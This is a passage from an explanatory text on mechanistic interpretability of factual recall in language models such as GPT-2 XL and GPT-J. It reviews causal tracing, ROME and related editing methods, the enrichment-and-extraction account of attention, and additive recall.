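The edits worked well. On 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert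 Millikan in astronomy and astrophysics, a mistake that the edit didn't cause.

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different tokens and layers. It worked best at the subject's last token. On reworded prompts, it worked best around layer 18, close to the peak in the MLP traces at layer 17. They took the match as confirmation that the MLPs at the early site store the facts.

### Editing success does not follow the trace

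Tracing and editing results match when each is averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also match for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing shows where a fact is stored, a fact whose trace peaks at layer 18 should be easier to edit at layer 18 than at layer 6.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default, and MEMIT, a successor that spreads its change over several layers, edits a similar range. Many of the facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and recorded how far the probability $p$ of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise:

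$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.90. For the same fact and layer, they also restored clean MLP outputs in windows of five layers and computed the share of the lost probability that this recovered, using the token with the largest effect.

The correlation between the two measures was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to the rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

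On its own, that regression is weaker evidence against causal tracing than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts for the trace to explain, and much of the layer effect probably comes from the poor results at layer 28. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, on several kinds of edit. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was left for the trace to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

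The other kinds of edit were further attempts to find a connection between causal tracing and successful editing. Knowing where a model stores a fact might help with erasing or strengthening that fact, even if it is of little use for inserting a false one. In practice it helped little or not at all. The connection was clearest in a task that copies the design of causal tracing and has no practical use, in which the edit has to make the model give the right answer even though noise has been added to the subject. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using causal tracing to choose the layer.

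### Overriding a fact and carrying a fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed in a layer where the trace is weak because it overrides the stored fact without changing it. Hidden states are running sums of what the layers add, so a strong enough "Paris" from layer 6 could outweigh the "Seattle" that other layers contribute. As Hase and colleagues put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising, because earlier work had shown that rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage it, which suggests that it matters where information enters the sum. Meng and colleagues had cited other work in which the order of layers could be changed with little effect on behaviour. If they are right about the middle layers, edits should succeed in many of them.

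Overriding also weakens the original argument for storage, because a successful edit would not show that the edited weights held the old fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example from a different task, getting the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca to answer questions truthfully. An earlier method used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and added a vector to their outputs. With that method, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the output matrices of all heads. They also tested 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had a high probe accuracy.

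The heads seemed special only when Wang and Veitch's edits were crude. ROME optimises its value vector too, so it may also be strong enough to work in places with no special connection to the fact. Wang and Veitch's result doesn't show that this happens in GPT-2's MLPs, because they edited attention heads to change truthfulness, but it does show that we need to compare an edit with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere before treating it as evidence of location. By the same reasoning, the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found doesn't prove that the traces are wrong.

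Editing may be a more useful test if the standard of success is stricter. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, edited facts in two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B, then checked whether the old answer came back when they asked a multiple-choice question or retrained the model on half of the edited facts. They compared several ways of choosing what to edit, including causal tracing and looking for MLPs that add the attribute to the subject's representation. For athletes, these lookup MLPs were in the layers where a probe for the athlete's sport rapidly became more accurate. Edits to the lookup MLPs held up better on both tests, while edits guided by tracing and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model. Guo and colleagues suspect that methods based on the final output tend to select components that extract and format the answer, so editing those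 components leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The location of an edit may therefore matter after all, but causal tracing seems to be a poor way to choose it.

Hase and colleagues' other explanation is that tracing finds where hidden representations carry information about the fact, while editing depends on where a change to the weights has the most influence. They still consider tracing informative and credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token.

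A layer can carry a fact without storing it. Suppose an MLP in layer 5 writes "located in Seattle" into the state at "Needle", and an MLP in layer 17 only amplifies it. Restoring layer 17's clean output in a corrupted run would bring back "Seattle", even though that layer's weights contain nothing about the Space Needle. Freezing layer 17 would also impair recall, because the signal would stay too weak. So the freezing test shows that recall depends on the middle MLPs, but not that they supply the fact first.

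### Traces of facts and of stock phrases

If tracing detects carried information, it should also respond when the model completes a familiar phrase and has no fact to look up. It does in GPT-2 XL, but at a different depth. An informal comparison of about 40 prompts, with noise on a single token in each, shows where the strongest effect moves from the noisy token to the last position:

| Type of prompt | Example | Approximate layers of the handover |
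|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | ".co." → "uk" | 7–13 |
| Stock phrase in plain English | "From Wikipedia, the free" → "encyclopedia" | 15–22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" → "Cardiff" | 25–35 |

All three types of prompt show an effect at the noisy token followed by one at the last position, so this pattern can't be a signature of factual memory. The depth at which the effect moves between the two positions may be more specific to facts. One possible reason for the difference in depth is that the model needs more layers to assemble information about Wales than to recognise a string. But the model also predicts stock phrases more confidently than facts, and the fact prompts have more words between the noisy token and the end. Spot checks suggested that the number of words makes little difference. Confidence is harder to rule out because the phrases a model has memorised are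 also easy for it to predict.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, made a larger comparison in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They point out that a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows about the author or because the name sounds Swedish. Their datasets separate four cases:

- **Exact recall:** the answer is correct and stable across rewordings, the subject is well known, and no shortcut such as the sound of a name explains the answer.
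- **Heuristics:** the model gives a stable answer about an invented person, so it can't have memorised it.
- **Guesswork:** the answer is of the right type, such as a city, but changes with the wording.
- **Generic text:** the prompt is an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia whose next word isn't a name or number.

Mid-layer MLPs were important for exact recall, as Meng and colleagues had found. When the model relied on heuristics or guesswork, late MLPs at the last position were critical instead. A trace can therefore help distinguish a recalled fact from a correct guess. However, mid-layer MLPs also mattered for generic text, where the model wasn't completing a fact. They may do a broader kind of processing that includes recalling facts.

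The comparison also raises doubts about the prompts in earlier studies. Saynova and colleagues judged that GPT-2 XL probably relies on heuristics for 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts it completes correctly. Another check found 365 prompts with subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact. Averaging traces over such prompts mixes different processes, so the peak may not describe any one of them well.

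### Swapping weights instead of activations

Intervening on the weights is a more direct way to look for storage. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a base model and a version of it with the same architecture and additional training. They give both models the same input, copy the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model, and measure how much of the trained model's behaviour appears. An activation copied from the trained model could carry a signal that arose in an earlier layer, but with a weight patch everything upstream still comes from the base model, so the copied weights must produce the effect themselves.

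They applied this to instruction following in three pairs of Llama models, with tasks such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. A single next word is little evidence of such behaviour, so they measured hidden states instead. They averaged the difference between the trained model's hidden states with and without the instruction, then checked how far a patch moved the base model's state in that direction. A score of 0 corresponds to the unpatched base model and 1 to the trained model.

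For the capital-letters task in Llama 3.2 3B, activation patching pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed mainly to MLP neurons in shallow layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons are a source of the signal and that the heads collect it and pass it on. As a check, they looked for the neurons that supply the 20 most important heads. Averaged over six tasks, weight patching had also found 35% of these neurons, and 54% for the head with the best match.

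Sun and colleagues did not test facts, and they write that extensions to other capabilities "remain to be validated". Their result shows that activation patching can highlight a collecting point instead of the source. It is not known whether the early site in GPT-2 XL is such a collecting point. Their method also requires a pair of models, one with the capability and one with less of it or none. No such pair exists for a fact that GPT-2 XL learned during its original training.

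Researchers can create a pair by teaching a model new facts. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-2 XL, on invented films and their casts. They then ran the original model on prompts that asked for an actor's co-star, but switched to the fine-tuned weights at selected positions. Using them only at the first actor's name and at the last position nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except at those positions left accuracy near zero. (They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five predictions.)

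In some cases, either position was enough on its own. When the fine-tuned weights at the actor's name were enough, they had added the new information to the actor's representation, and the original weights could extract it. This agrees with the account by Meng and colleagues, and GPT-2 XL seemed to rely on this mechanism more than the other models did. In Gemma and Llama 3, however, the fine-tuned weights at the last position could often supply the co-star even though the actor's name had been processed by the original weights, which contained no information about the film.

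To narrow this down, Nief and colleagues trained another model on sentences of the same form that didn't contain the facts. Starting from that model, they recovered most of the performance by replacing only the attention output matrices and the MLPs at the last position, mostly in the last quarter of the layers. Some of the storage for these facts was therefore in late layers and was used at the last position, far from the early site. But fine-tuning on a thousand invented films may distribute facts differently from the original training, so we can't conclude from these experiments where GPT-2 XL stores the location of the Space Needle.

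## By what route does a fact reach the answer?

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", GPT-2 has to produce "Apple" at the last token, "by", wherever it stores the fact. Geva and colleagues studied how the answer gets there in GPT-J and in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the version Meng and colleagues had traced. In their account, early MLP sublayers add much of what the model has learned about Beats Music to the hidden state at "Music", a step they call enrichment. Information about the relation moves from "is owned" to "by". Attention heads in higher layers then use the relation to retrieve "Apple" from the state at "Music" and write it to "by", a step they call extraction.

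Some steps are better supported than others, because some of the evidence comes from changes in the model's answer and some from reading hidden states with the logit lens.

### The relation arrives before the subject

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on prompts that the models completed correctly. They used attention knockout to stop the last position from attending to the subject positions, the non-subject positions or itself.

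Blocking the subject had its largest effect in the middle and upper layers, where it lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, which would take a probability of 0.50 down to 0.20. Blocking the non-subject positions lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

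The first token of the prompt inflates both figures. It belongs to the subject in "Beats Music is owned by", but to the non-subject positions in "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is". Blocking it usually hurts the prediction whichever token it is. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token, which keeps the other positions from mixing too much of each other's information. If the training texts don't always start with the same special marker, this "attention sink" forms at whatever token comes first. Blocking the sink moves its share of attention to other positions, which probably disrupts the model whatever fact it is recalling.

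When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking non-subject positions shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Both peaks remained, in the same order. The 40% may be too low, because this version of the experiment doesn't block one-token subjects at the start of a prompt.

Information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers whether the subject came before or after the relation.

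Geva and colleagues also tested which part of the subject matters by blocking all subject positions but one in GPT-2. The probability of the model's prediction typically fell by 50% to 100% when the subject's last token was blocked, but the prediction usually survived when that token was the one left open. This fits how attention works, since only the last token of a name can attend to the whole name.

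### Enrichment at the subject's last token

To measure how much a hidden state contains about a subject, Geva and colleagues defined the attributes rate. They first build a list of words related to the subject:

1. Search Wikipedia for the subject and retrieve 100 paragraphs.
2. Keep only the paragraphs that contain the subject's exact name in the text or title. This left between 50 and 60 per subject on average.
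3. Split them into tokens and remove duplicates, common words and tokens shorter than three characters.

The result is a set $\mathcal{A}_s$ of candidate attributes for the subject $s$, with an average of 1,154 tokens for GPT-2. They then apply the logit lens to a hidden state, take the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the 50 highest-scoring tokens and compute

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

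If 20 of the 50 tokens are on the list, the rate is 40%. Tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would score about 2.3%.

The rate at the subject's last token rose throughout the layers and reached nearly 50% in both models. From the intermediate layers on, it was much higher than at the subject's first token, the token after the subject or the last position. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the lens shows mostly "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25 of GPT-2. By layer 35 it shows "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers".

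The embeddings of the subject's tokens can't account for much of this. Averaging them for each subject and applying the lens gave a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Even using the best single token for each subject gave average rates of only 19.3% and 28.6%.

Sublayer knockout suggests that the MLPs are the main source of enrichment. In GPT-2, removing early MLP outputs at the subject's last token lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, so a rate of 50% would fall to about 6%. Removing attention outputs lowered the rate by less than 30%. Meng and colleagues had emphasised MLPs in the middle layers, but these results suggest that early MLPs contribute too.

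An MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its second matrix, $W_F$, and we can apply the lens to each column separately. For the conductor Leonard Bernstein, a column in layer 4 that contributes strongly to the sum favours "violin", "rehearsal" and "opera". For Beats Music, a column in layer 20 favours "Technologies", "Apple" and "iPod". Geva and colleagues found these examples by hand and did not measure how common they are.

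The attributes rate is limited because it counts related words whether or not they express a fact about the subject. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok", which would count if it appeared in any of the retrieved paragraphs. A high rate also doesn't show that the state contains the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

### Extraction by attention

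Geva and colleagues suspected that what the last position reads from the subject is the attribute itself. To test this, they applied the lens to each attention output at the last position, $a_N^{\ell}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. An extraction event occurs in layer $\ell$ if the token with the highest score is the model's final answer:

$$\arg\max\,(E\,a_N^{\ell}) = \arg\max\,(p_N^{L})$$

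Here $E$ is the embedding matrix, which GPT-2 also uses for its final readout, and $p_N^{L}$ is the model's output distribution after the last layer $L$. For Beats Music, an event would occur if applying the lens to one attention output at "by" ranked "Apple" first among the roughly 50,000 tokens.

In GPT-2, attention produced an event in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. These events occurred in the upper layers, where blocking the subject also does the most damage. MLP outputs at the last position produced an event for only 31.3%. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%.

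Geva and colleagues then combined this measure with attention knockout. The table shows how often attention still produced an extraction event when the last position could read only part of the prompt.

| What the last position could read | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Everything except the subject's last token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
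| Everything except itself and the subject's last token | 32.8% | 40.3% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the subject and itself | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Only the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Only the subject's last token | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| Only itself | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| Only the first token | 0% | 0% |

Any of these blocks removes a large part of the extraction events. In GPT-2, more events survived when only the subject's last token and the last position were readable than when the whole subject was readable but the last position was not. Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is at these two positions. On this reading, the last position supplies the relation, which it has already taken in, and the subject's last token supplies the attribute.

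The GPT-J results support this less well. Attention produced an event for only 34.8% of prompts when the last position could attend to just these two positions, compared with 45.6% when it could attend to just the subject. One possible reason is again the first token, which belongs to the subject in many prompts and would be blocked if the last position could attend to only the subject's last token.

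Attention still extracts the answer for about a third of GPT-2's prompts when the last position can read only itself, presumably because information about the subject reached that position before the blocked window of layers began. Geva and colleagues mention this kind of leakage as a limitation of the method. The 0% in the bottom row fits the idea that the first token absorbs attention without contributing anything to the answer.

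An extraction event could also occur if "Apple" were already at the top of the lens readout at "Music" and attention merely copied it. To check, Geva and colleagues looked up the attribute's rank in the subject's state at every extraction event. The average rank was 999.5, compared with 1 in the attention output. On average, the attribute was among the top 2% of the vocabulary but far below many other candidates, so the 50 tokens used for the attributes rate often don't include the attribute the model reports. A few very poor ranks can raise an average a lot, so the typical rank may be better.

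Extraction depends on how far the subject's state has developed. Geva and colleagues saved the states at the subject positions after layers 0 (the embeddings), 1, 5, 10 and 20, and fed these early states to the attention sublayers in all later layers in place of the updated ones. This lowered GPT-2's extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same to the non-subject positions had a weaker effect, because their states are nearly ready after a single layer. The extraction rate was 0.05 with their embeddings and 0.59 with their states from layer 1.

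### Attention heads that contain facts

If the attribute ranks around 1,000th in the subject's state and first in the attention output, something in between must raise it. Geva and colleagues propose that the heads' own weights do part of this work. A head transforms what it reads with its value and output matrices, whose product is $W_{VO}$. Multiplying this product by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a table with a score for every pair of tokens:

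$$G = E^{\top} W_{VO}\, E$$

The row for "iPod" shows which tokens the head would favour if it read the embedding of "iPod". In one head in layer 37 of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens in this row include "Macintosh", "Mac" and "Apple". For each extraction event, Geva and colleagues checked whether any head had the attribute among its ten highest-scoring tokens for one of the subject's tokens. They found such a head for 30.2% of events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these mappings from subject to attribute were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

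Seven heads in GPT-2 each extracted the attribute for at least 10% of the prompts. Their highest-scoring pairs cover hundreds of associations, such as "Finland" with "Finnish" and "Korea" with "Seoul". Geva and colleagues call these heads "knowledge hubs".

Some of the mappings look more like guesses than facts about a subject. One head links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "stadt" to "Germany". For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, the token "van", which is common in Dutch names, leads to "Amsterdam". This agrees with evidence from Saynova and colleagues that GPT-2 XL often relies on heuristics for such prompts. Attention heads could store these patterns while MLPs store facts about individual people.

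The table $G$ is also only an approximation, because a head in layer 37 reads a state that 36 layers have already changed, not a raw embedding. Removing heads shows whether they matter in practice, and Elhelo and Geva (2024) did this for a range of relations in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They used a similar table to score each head by how many known pairs, such as France and Paris, its weights contain. Then they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, up to 150 in Pythia 12B.

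| Task in Pythia 12B | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

In these two cases, accuracy on control tasks with other relations hardly changed. The drops were often smaller in Llama 3.1 models, though usually still larger than for random heads. Country names are an easy case because a single token often identifies the subject, so the results may not carry over to obscure people or companies. But the results do show that a mapping found in a head's weights can predict which heads the model needs.

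### The three steps for Beats Music

For "Beats Music is owned by", the full account runs as follows:

1. **Enrichment.** Attention brings "Beats" and "Music" together at the position of "Music". MLP sublayers in the early and middle layers then add associations with the company, such as technology, iPods and Apple. They are the same whatever the prompt goes on to ask about the company.
2. **Relation transfer.** In relatively early layers, "by" reads from "is" and "owned". Its hidden state now reflects that the answer should be an owner.
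3. **Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention heads at "by" read from "Music". The query depends on the relation, and the heads' output favours "Apple" over the company's other associations. Later layers add to this, and the model predicts "Apple".

The order of this list is partly for presentation. Enrichment and relation transfer happen at different positions and can overlap, while extraction needs both.

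A gradient analysis of the same prompt gives similar results. Geva and colleagues multiplied each hidden state by the gradient of the answer's logit, which estimates how much the state contributes to "Apple". The subject positions stayed relevant until deep in the network, whereas "owned" was relevant only in the first few layers. Across the dataset, the subject remained relevant for about two thirds of the model's depth.

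This account is now the usual starting point for research on factual recall. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, call a version of it the "canonical picture" but note that later work adds further mechanisms. For example, *Back Attention* (2025) describes four stages, including enrichment and extraction at the relation's positions.

### Which steps depend on the logit lens?

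Most of these experiments intervene in the model, but only some measure the effect on the answer. The others use the lens to measure the effect.

| Claim | Intervention | How the effect was measured |
|---|---|---|
| The last position reads the relation earlier than the subject | Blocked attention edges | Probability of the answer |
| The subject's last token is the critical one | Blocked attention edges | Probability of the answer |
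| Early MLPs enrich the subject | Sublayer outputs set to zero | Attributes rate (lens) |
| Attention extracts the attribute | Blocked attention edges | Extraction rate (lens) |
| Extraction needs an enriched subject | Early subject states reused | Extraction rate (lens) |
| Heads contain subject–attribute mappings | None | Token pairs in the weights |

The first two claims are the most secure because they don't depend on assumptions about how the model encodes information. For the next three, the intervention shows that changing the network alters a readout, but this doesn't establish that the model uses what the readout displays. *PatchLens* points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in a middle layer.

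Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is approximate, especially in early layers. They doubt that this alone explains the rise in the attributes rate, since the rate is low for embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate. But the lens's inaccuracy could make enrichment look later or more gradual than it is. *Patchscopes* (2024) reads a hidden state by inserting it into a separate prompt and letting the model continue. This method recovered many attributes from a subject's state without its original context, and in early layers it consistently did better than trained probes.

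Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested enrichment without the lens. They ran 2,000 CounterFact prompts through each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and froze the subject's state after a given layer so that all higher layers received the same state. This resembles the early-state test in GPT-2, except that they checked the model's actual answer. For each prompt, they found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the state and the answer stayed correct. That layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, although some prompts needed 15 or 20 layers.

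In these models, the subject's state is usually good enough to produce the answer long before the upper layers. This supports the idea that early layers enrich the subject's state. But GPT-2's attributes rate may rise gradually partly because the information changes format, becoming easier to read in vocabulary terms after it is already usable. The comparison can't settle this because the models are different.

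Hochman and colleagues then tested which early layers the model needs to recall a fact. They let the subject pass through only some layers and filled the others with states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. For most facts the model needed several layers, but it could often skip some in between. A third of the paths in Llama and more than three quarters in Qwen left out at least one layer. For about 80% of facts, the search also found an alternative set of layers that worked, though Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model normally uses these alternatives. Enrichment therefore seems to involve several steps that can differ from fact to fact, which is hard to reconcile with a single lookup in one MLP.

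An experiment that measures answers also supports the extraction step. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They measured how strongly each head at the last position attends to the subject's last token. Changing the relation redistributed this attention among the heads far more than changing the year did.

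They then picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and removed from these heads only the contribution of the subject's last token. On prompts they had not used to pick the heads, this changed the top prediction in 52% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Removing contributions of similar size from random heads in the same layers changed it in 8% to 12%.

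This is good evidence that the relation influences which heads read the subject, and that the answer depends on what those heads read. It does not show that the heads output "Real Madrid" itself, since they could output something less specific that later MLPs turn into the club's name. The main evidence that attention itself produces the attribute is still the extraction rate.

### Prompts without an extraction event

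Attention produced no extraction event for 31.8% of GPT-2's prompts and 23.3% of GPT-J's, even though the models answered all of them correctly. The strict definition may explain some of these cases. If "Apple" ranked second in five attention outputs and a different token ranked first in each, the sum could still rank "Apple" first, but none of the five would count. The definition can also be too loose. It ignores the size of an output, so a very small one with "Apple" at the top counts as an event even if it barely affects the final logits.

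In other cases, the MLPs at the last position may extract the fact. Geva and colleagues report MLP extraction events without an attention event in 10.2% of cases. It isn't clear whether this is a share of all prompts or only of those with an MLP event. About 22% of GPT-2's prompts showed no event in either sublayer on the first reading, and about 29% on the second.

The experiments with years show how attention could supply information that the answer depends on without an extraction event. Niwa and colleagues took what the last position reads directly from the year, such as 2010, and added it to a run with a different year. This restored 37% to 49% of the difference in logits between the two years' answers, but almost none of it when they kept the MLP outputs at the last position fixed. The attention output carried information about the year, but it didn't favour one club over another until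 the MLPs had processed it. If GPT-2 sometimes handles a subject in the same way, the lens would find no answer in the attention output, although blocking that attention would still damage the prediction.

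## Does one route carry a fact, or do several add up?

The model adds up the outputs of many components before it predicts a word, so "Apple" could be its top prediction even if no single output ranks it first. To test this, researchers need to measure small contributions to the answer as well as decisive ones.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

Direct logit attribution is the name for splitting a token's logit into one direct contribution from each component at the last position. If $u_t$ is the vector that the unembedding matrix holds for token $t$, then

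$$\text{logit}(t) = \sum_k c_k \cdot u_t$$

The vectors $c_k$ are the embedding at the last position and the outputs of all heads and MLPs there. The method treats the final normalisation as a fixed scaling factor.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, split each head's contribution further, by the position that the head reads from. The share of position $j$ is

$$A_{Nj}\; x_j^{\top} W_{VO}\, u_t$$

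where $A_{Nj}$ is the attention weight from the last position to $j$. In the earlier example of a head that attends to four places, the subject's share is 1.2 and the first token's is zero, whereas blocking them changes the logit by −1.157 and +1.3. Direct attribution breaks down what happened in the normal run, while a knockout measures what would happen without a connection.

Direct attribution needs only one run of the model, but it misses indirect contributions, such as those of the MLPs at "Music".

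### Four kinds of contribution

Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, using a small handwritten set of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each prompt they compared two sets of candidates. One contains attributes of the subject, such as Rome and Italy, and the other contains attributes that fit the relation, such as Italy, Spain and China. The correct answer belongs to both. They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

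- **Subject heads** get at least ten times as much of their contribution to the answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. They raise attributes of the subject whatever the prompt asks. One such head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They raise many countries or many sports, with little regard for the subject.
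- **Mixed heads** read from both places. They tend to favour the correct answer even in what they read from the relation's tokens, probably because information about the subject has already moved there.
- **MLPs** raise many attributes that fit the relation, without favouring the correct one.

A small example with invented numbers shows how such contributions can add up. It leaves out mixed heads and considers only four candidates.

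| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Rome | Spain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | **2.4** | 0 | 0 |
| Relation head | 1.5 | 0 | **1.8** | 1.6 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0 | **1.2** | 1.1 |
| Sum | **4.5** | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Probability | **0.66** | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The subject head alone would rank "Rome" first, and the relation head and MLPs would rank "Spain" first. Only "Italy" gets support from all three. Removing the relation head would lower the probability of "Italy" to 0.54 but leave it the top answer.

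Chughtai and colleagues describe recall as additive if it meets three conditions: several components each raise the correct answer's score, their outputs differ in kind, and the outputs together favour the correct answer even if no single one ranks it first. They suspect that models often work like this because summing a few simple signals takes fewer steps than computing the answer in one long chain. Raising the scores of some wrong candidates does little harm if the correct one ends up well ahead.

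### What this changes about extraction

In the three-step account, the relation shapes the query at the last position, and attention heads then retrieve the requested attribute. In the additive account, part of the selection happens only when the model sums the outputs of its components. A subject head can supply "basketball" in answer to a question about a country, and the outputs of the relation heads and MLPs then outweigh it in the sum. This would explain why Chughtai and colleagues often found both other attributes of the subject and wrong answers of the requested type among a model's highest-scoring tokens.

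The two accounts are compatible. The relation can still change how strongly a subject head attends to the subject, and experiments by Niwa and colleagues suggest this influence matters. But "extraction" now covers several processes, some of which don't read from the subject.

Additive recall may also explain why some prompts have no extraction event. In the example, if the subject head and the relation head are in the same layer, their combined output ranks Italy first, at 3.5 to Rome's 2.4, and counts as an event. If the heads are in different layers, neither output counts, although the final logits are the same.

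The choice of measure can hide half of the mechanism. If we compare the logits of Italy and Spain, the subject head contributes 2.0 to the difference, while the relation head contributes −0.3 because it raises both countries' logits. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of research on the John and Mary sentences, where comparing the logits of the two names shows how the model chooses between them but not how it determines that a name should come next.

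The evidence for the four mechanisms is mostly direct contributions, so it can't rule out that some heads matter more through later MLPs. Chughtai and colleagues also patched a few relation heads. This didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that the heads' outputs don't depend on the subject. Their preliminary results indicate that this independence is weaker in larger models.

### An account centred on the relation

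Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relation Also Knows* (AAAI) that earlier accounts neglect what the model recalls from the relation. They repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring clean outputs at the last relation token raised the answer's probability by 2.23 percentage points on average across layers, compared with at most 0.06 points at any other position.

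In these prompts, though, the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, and restoring clean outputs there would help with almost any task. In Llama 2, the effect at that position was only 0.06 points.

Liu and colleagues also adapted the attributes rate. They collected 200 attributes for each relation from Wikidata and counted how many appeared among the top 50 tokens in the logit lens at the last position. In GPT-2 XL the rate rose until about layer 36 of 48. Removing MLP outputs lowered the rate much more than removing attention outputs. The rank of the correct answer improved over the same layers, with a rank correlation of 0.97. They conclude that the MLPs accumulate attributes that fit the relation, and that the model extracts the answer from those attributes.

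Their account of what MLPs do agrees with the results from Pythia. Their conclusion about extraction is less certain, because any two quantities that rise steadily through the layers will correlate strongly. A set of candidate countries also doesn't determine which one contains the Colosseum. That information has to come from the subject, so the relation-centred account describes one of the contributions that add up to the answer.

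### Why edits to a subject spread

Liu and colleagues use their account to explain a weakness of ROME, the editing method that changes an MLP's response at the subject's last token. After ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model may also give British answers to questions about his wife. The state at "Reus" can't depend on the question that follows, so an edit there applies whether the question is about citizenship or marriage.

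Their alternative, RETS, edits a later MLP at the last relation token, where the state can reflect both the subject and the relation. An added constraint protects facts about other subjects. The table gives the percentage of successful tests in GPT-2 XL.

| Test | ROME | RETS | RETS without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer beats old one | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The same with a reworded prompt | 96.4 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
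| Other facts about the same subject survive | 41.1 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| The same relation for other subjects survives | 76.0 | 68.6 | 35.1 |

ROME's edits also change other facts about Reus, while unconstrained edits at the relation also change other people's citizenship. The constraint prevents much, but not all, of the second problem, and RETS handles rewordings worse. Liu and colleagues' overall score is slightly higher for RETS in GPT-2 XL and for ROME in GPT-J.

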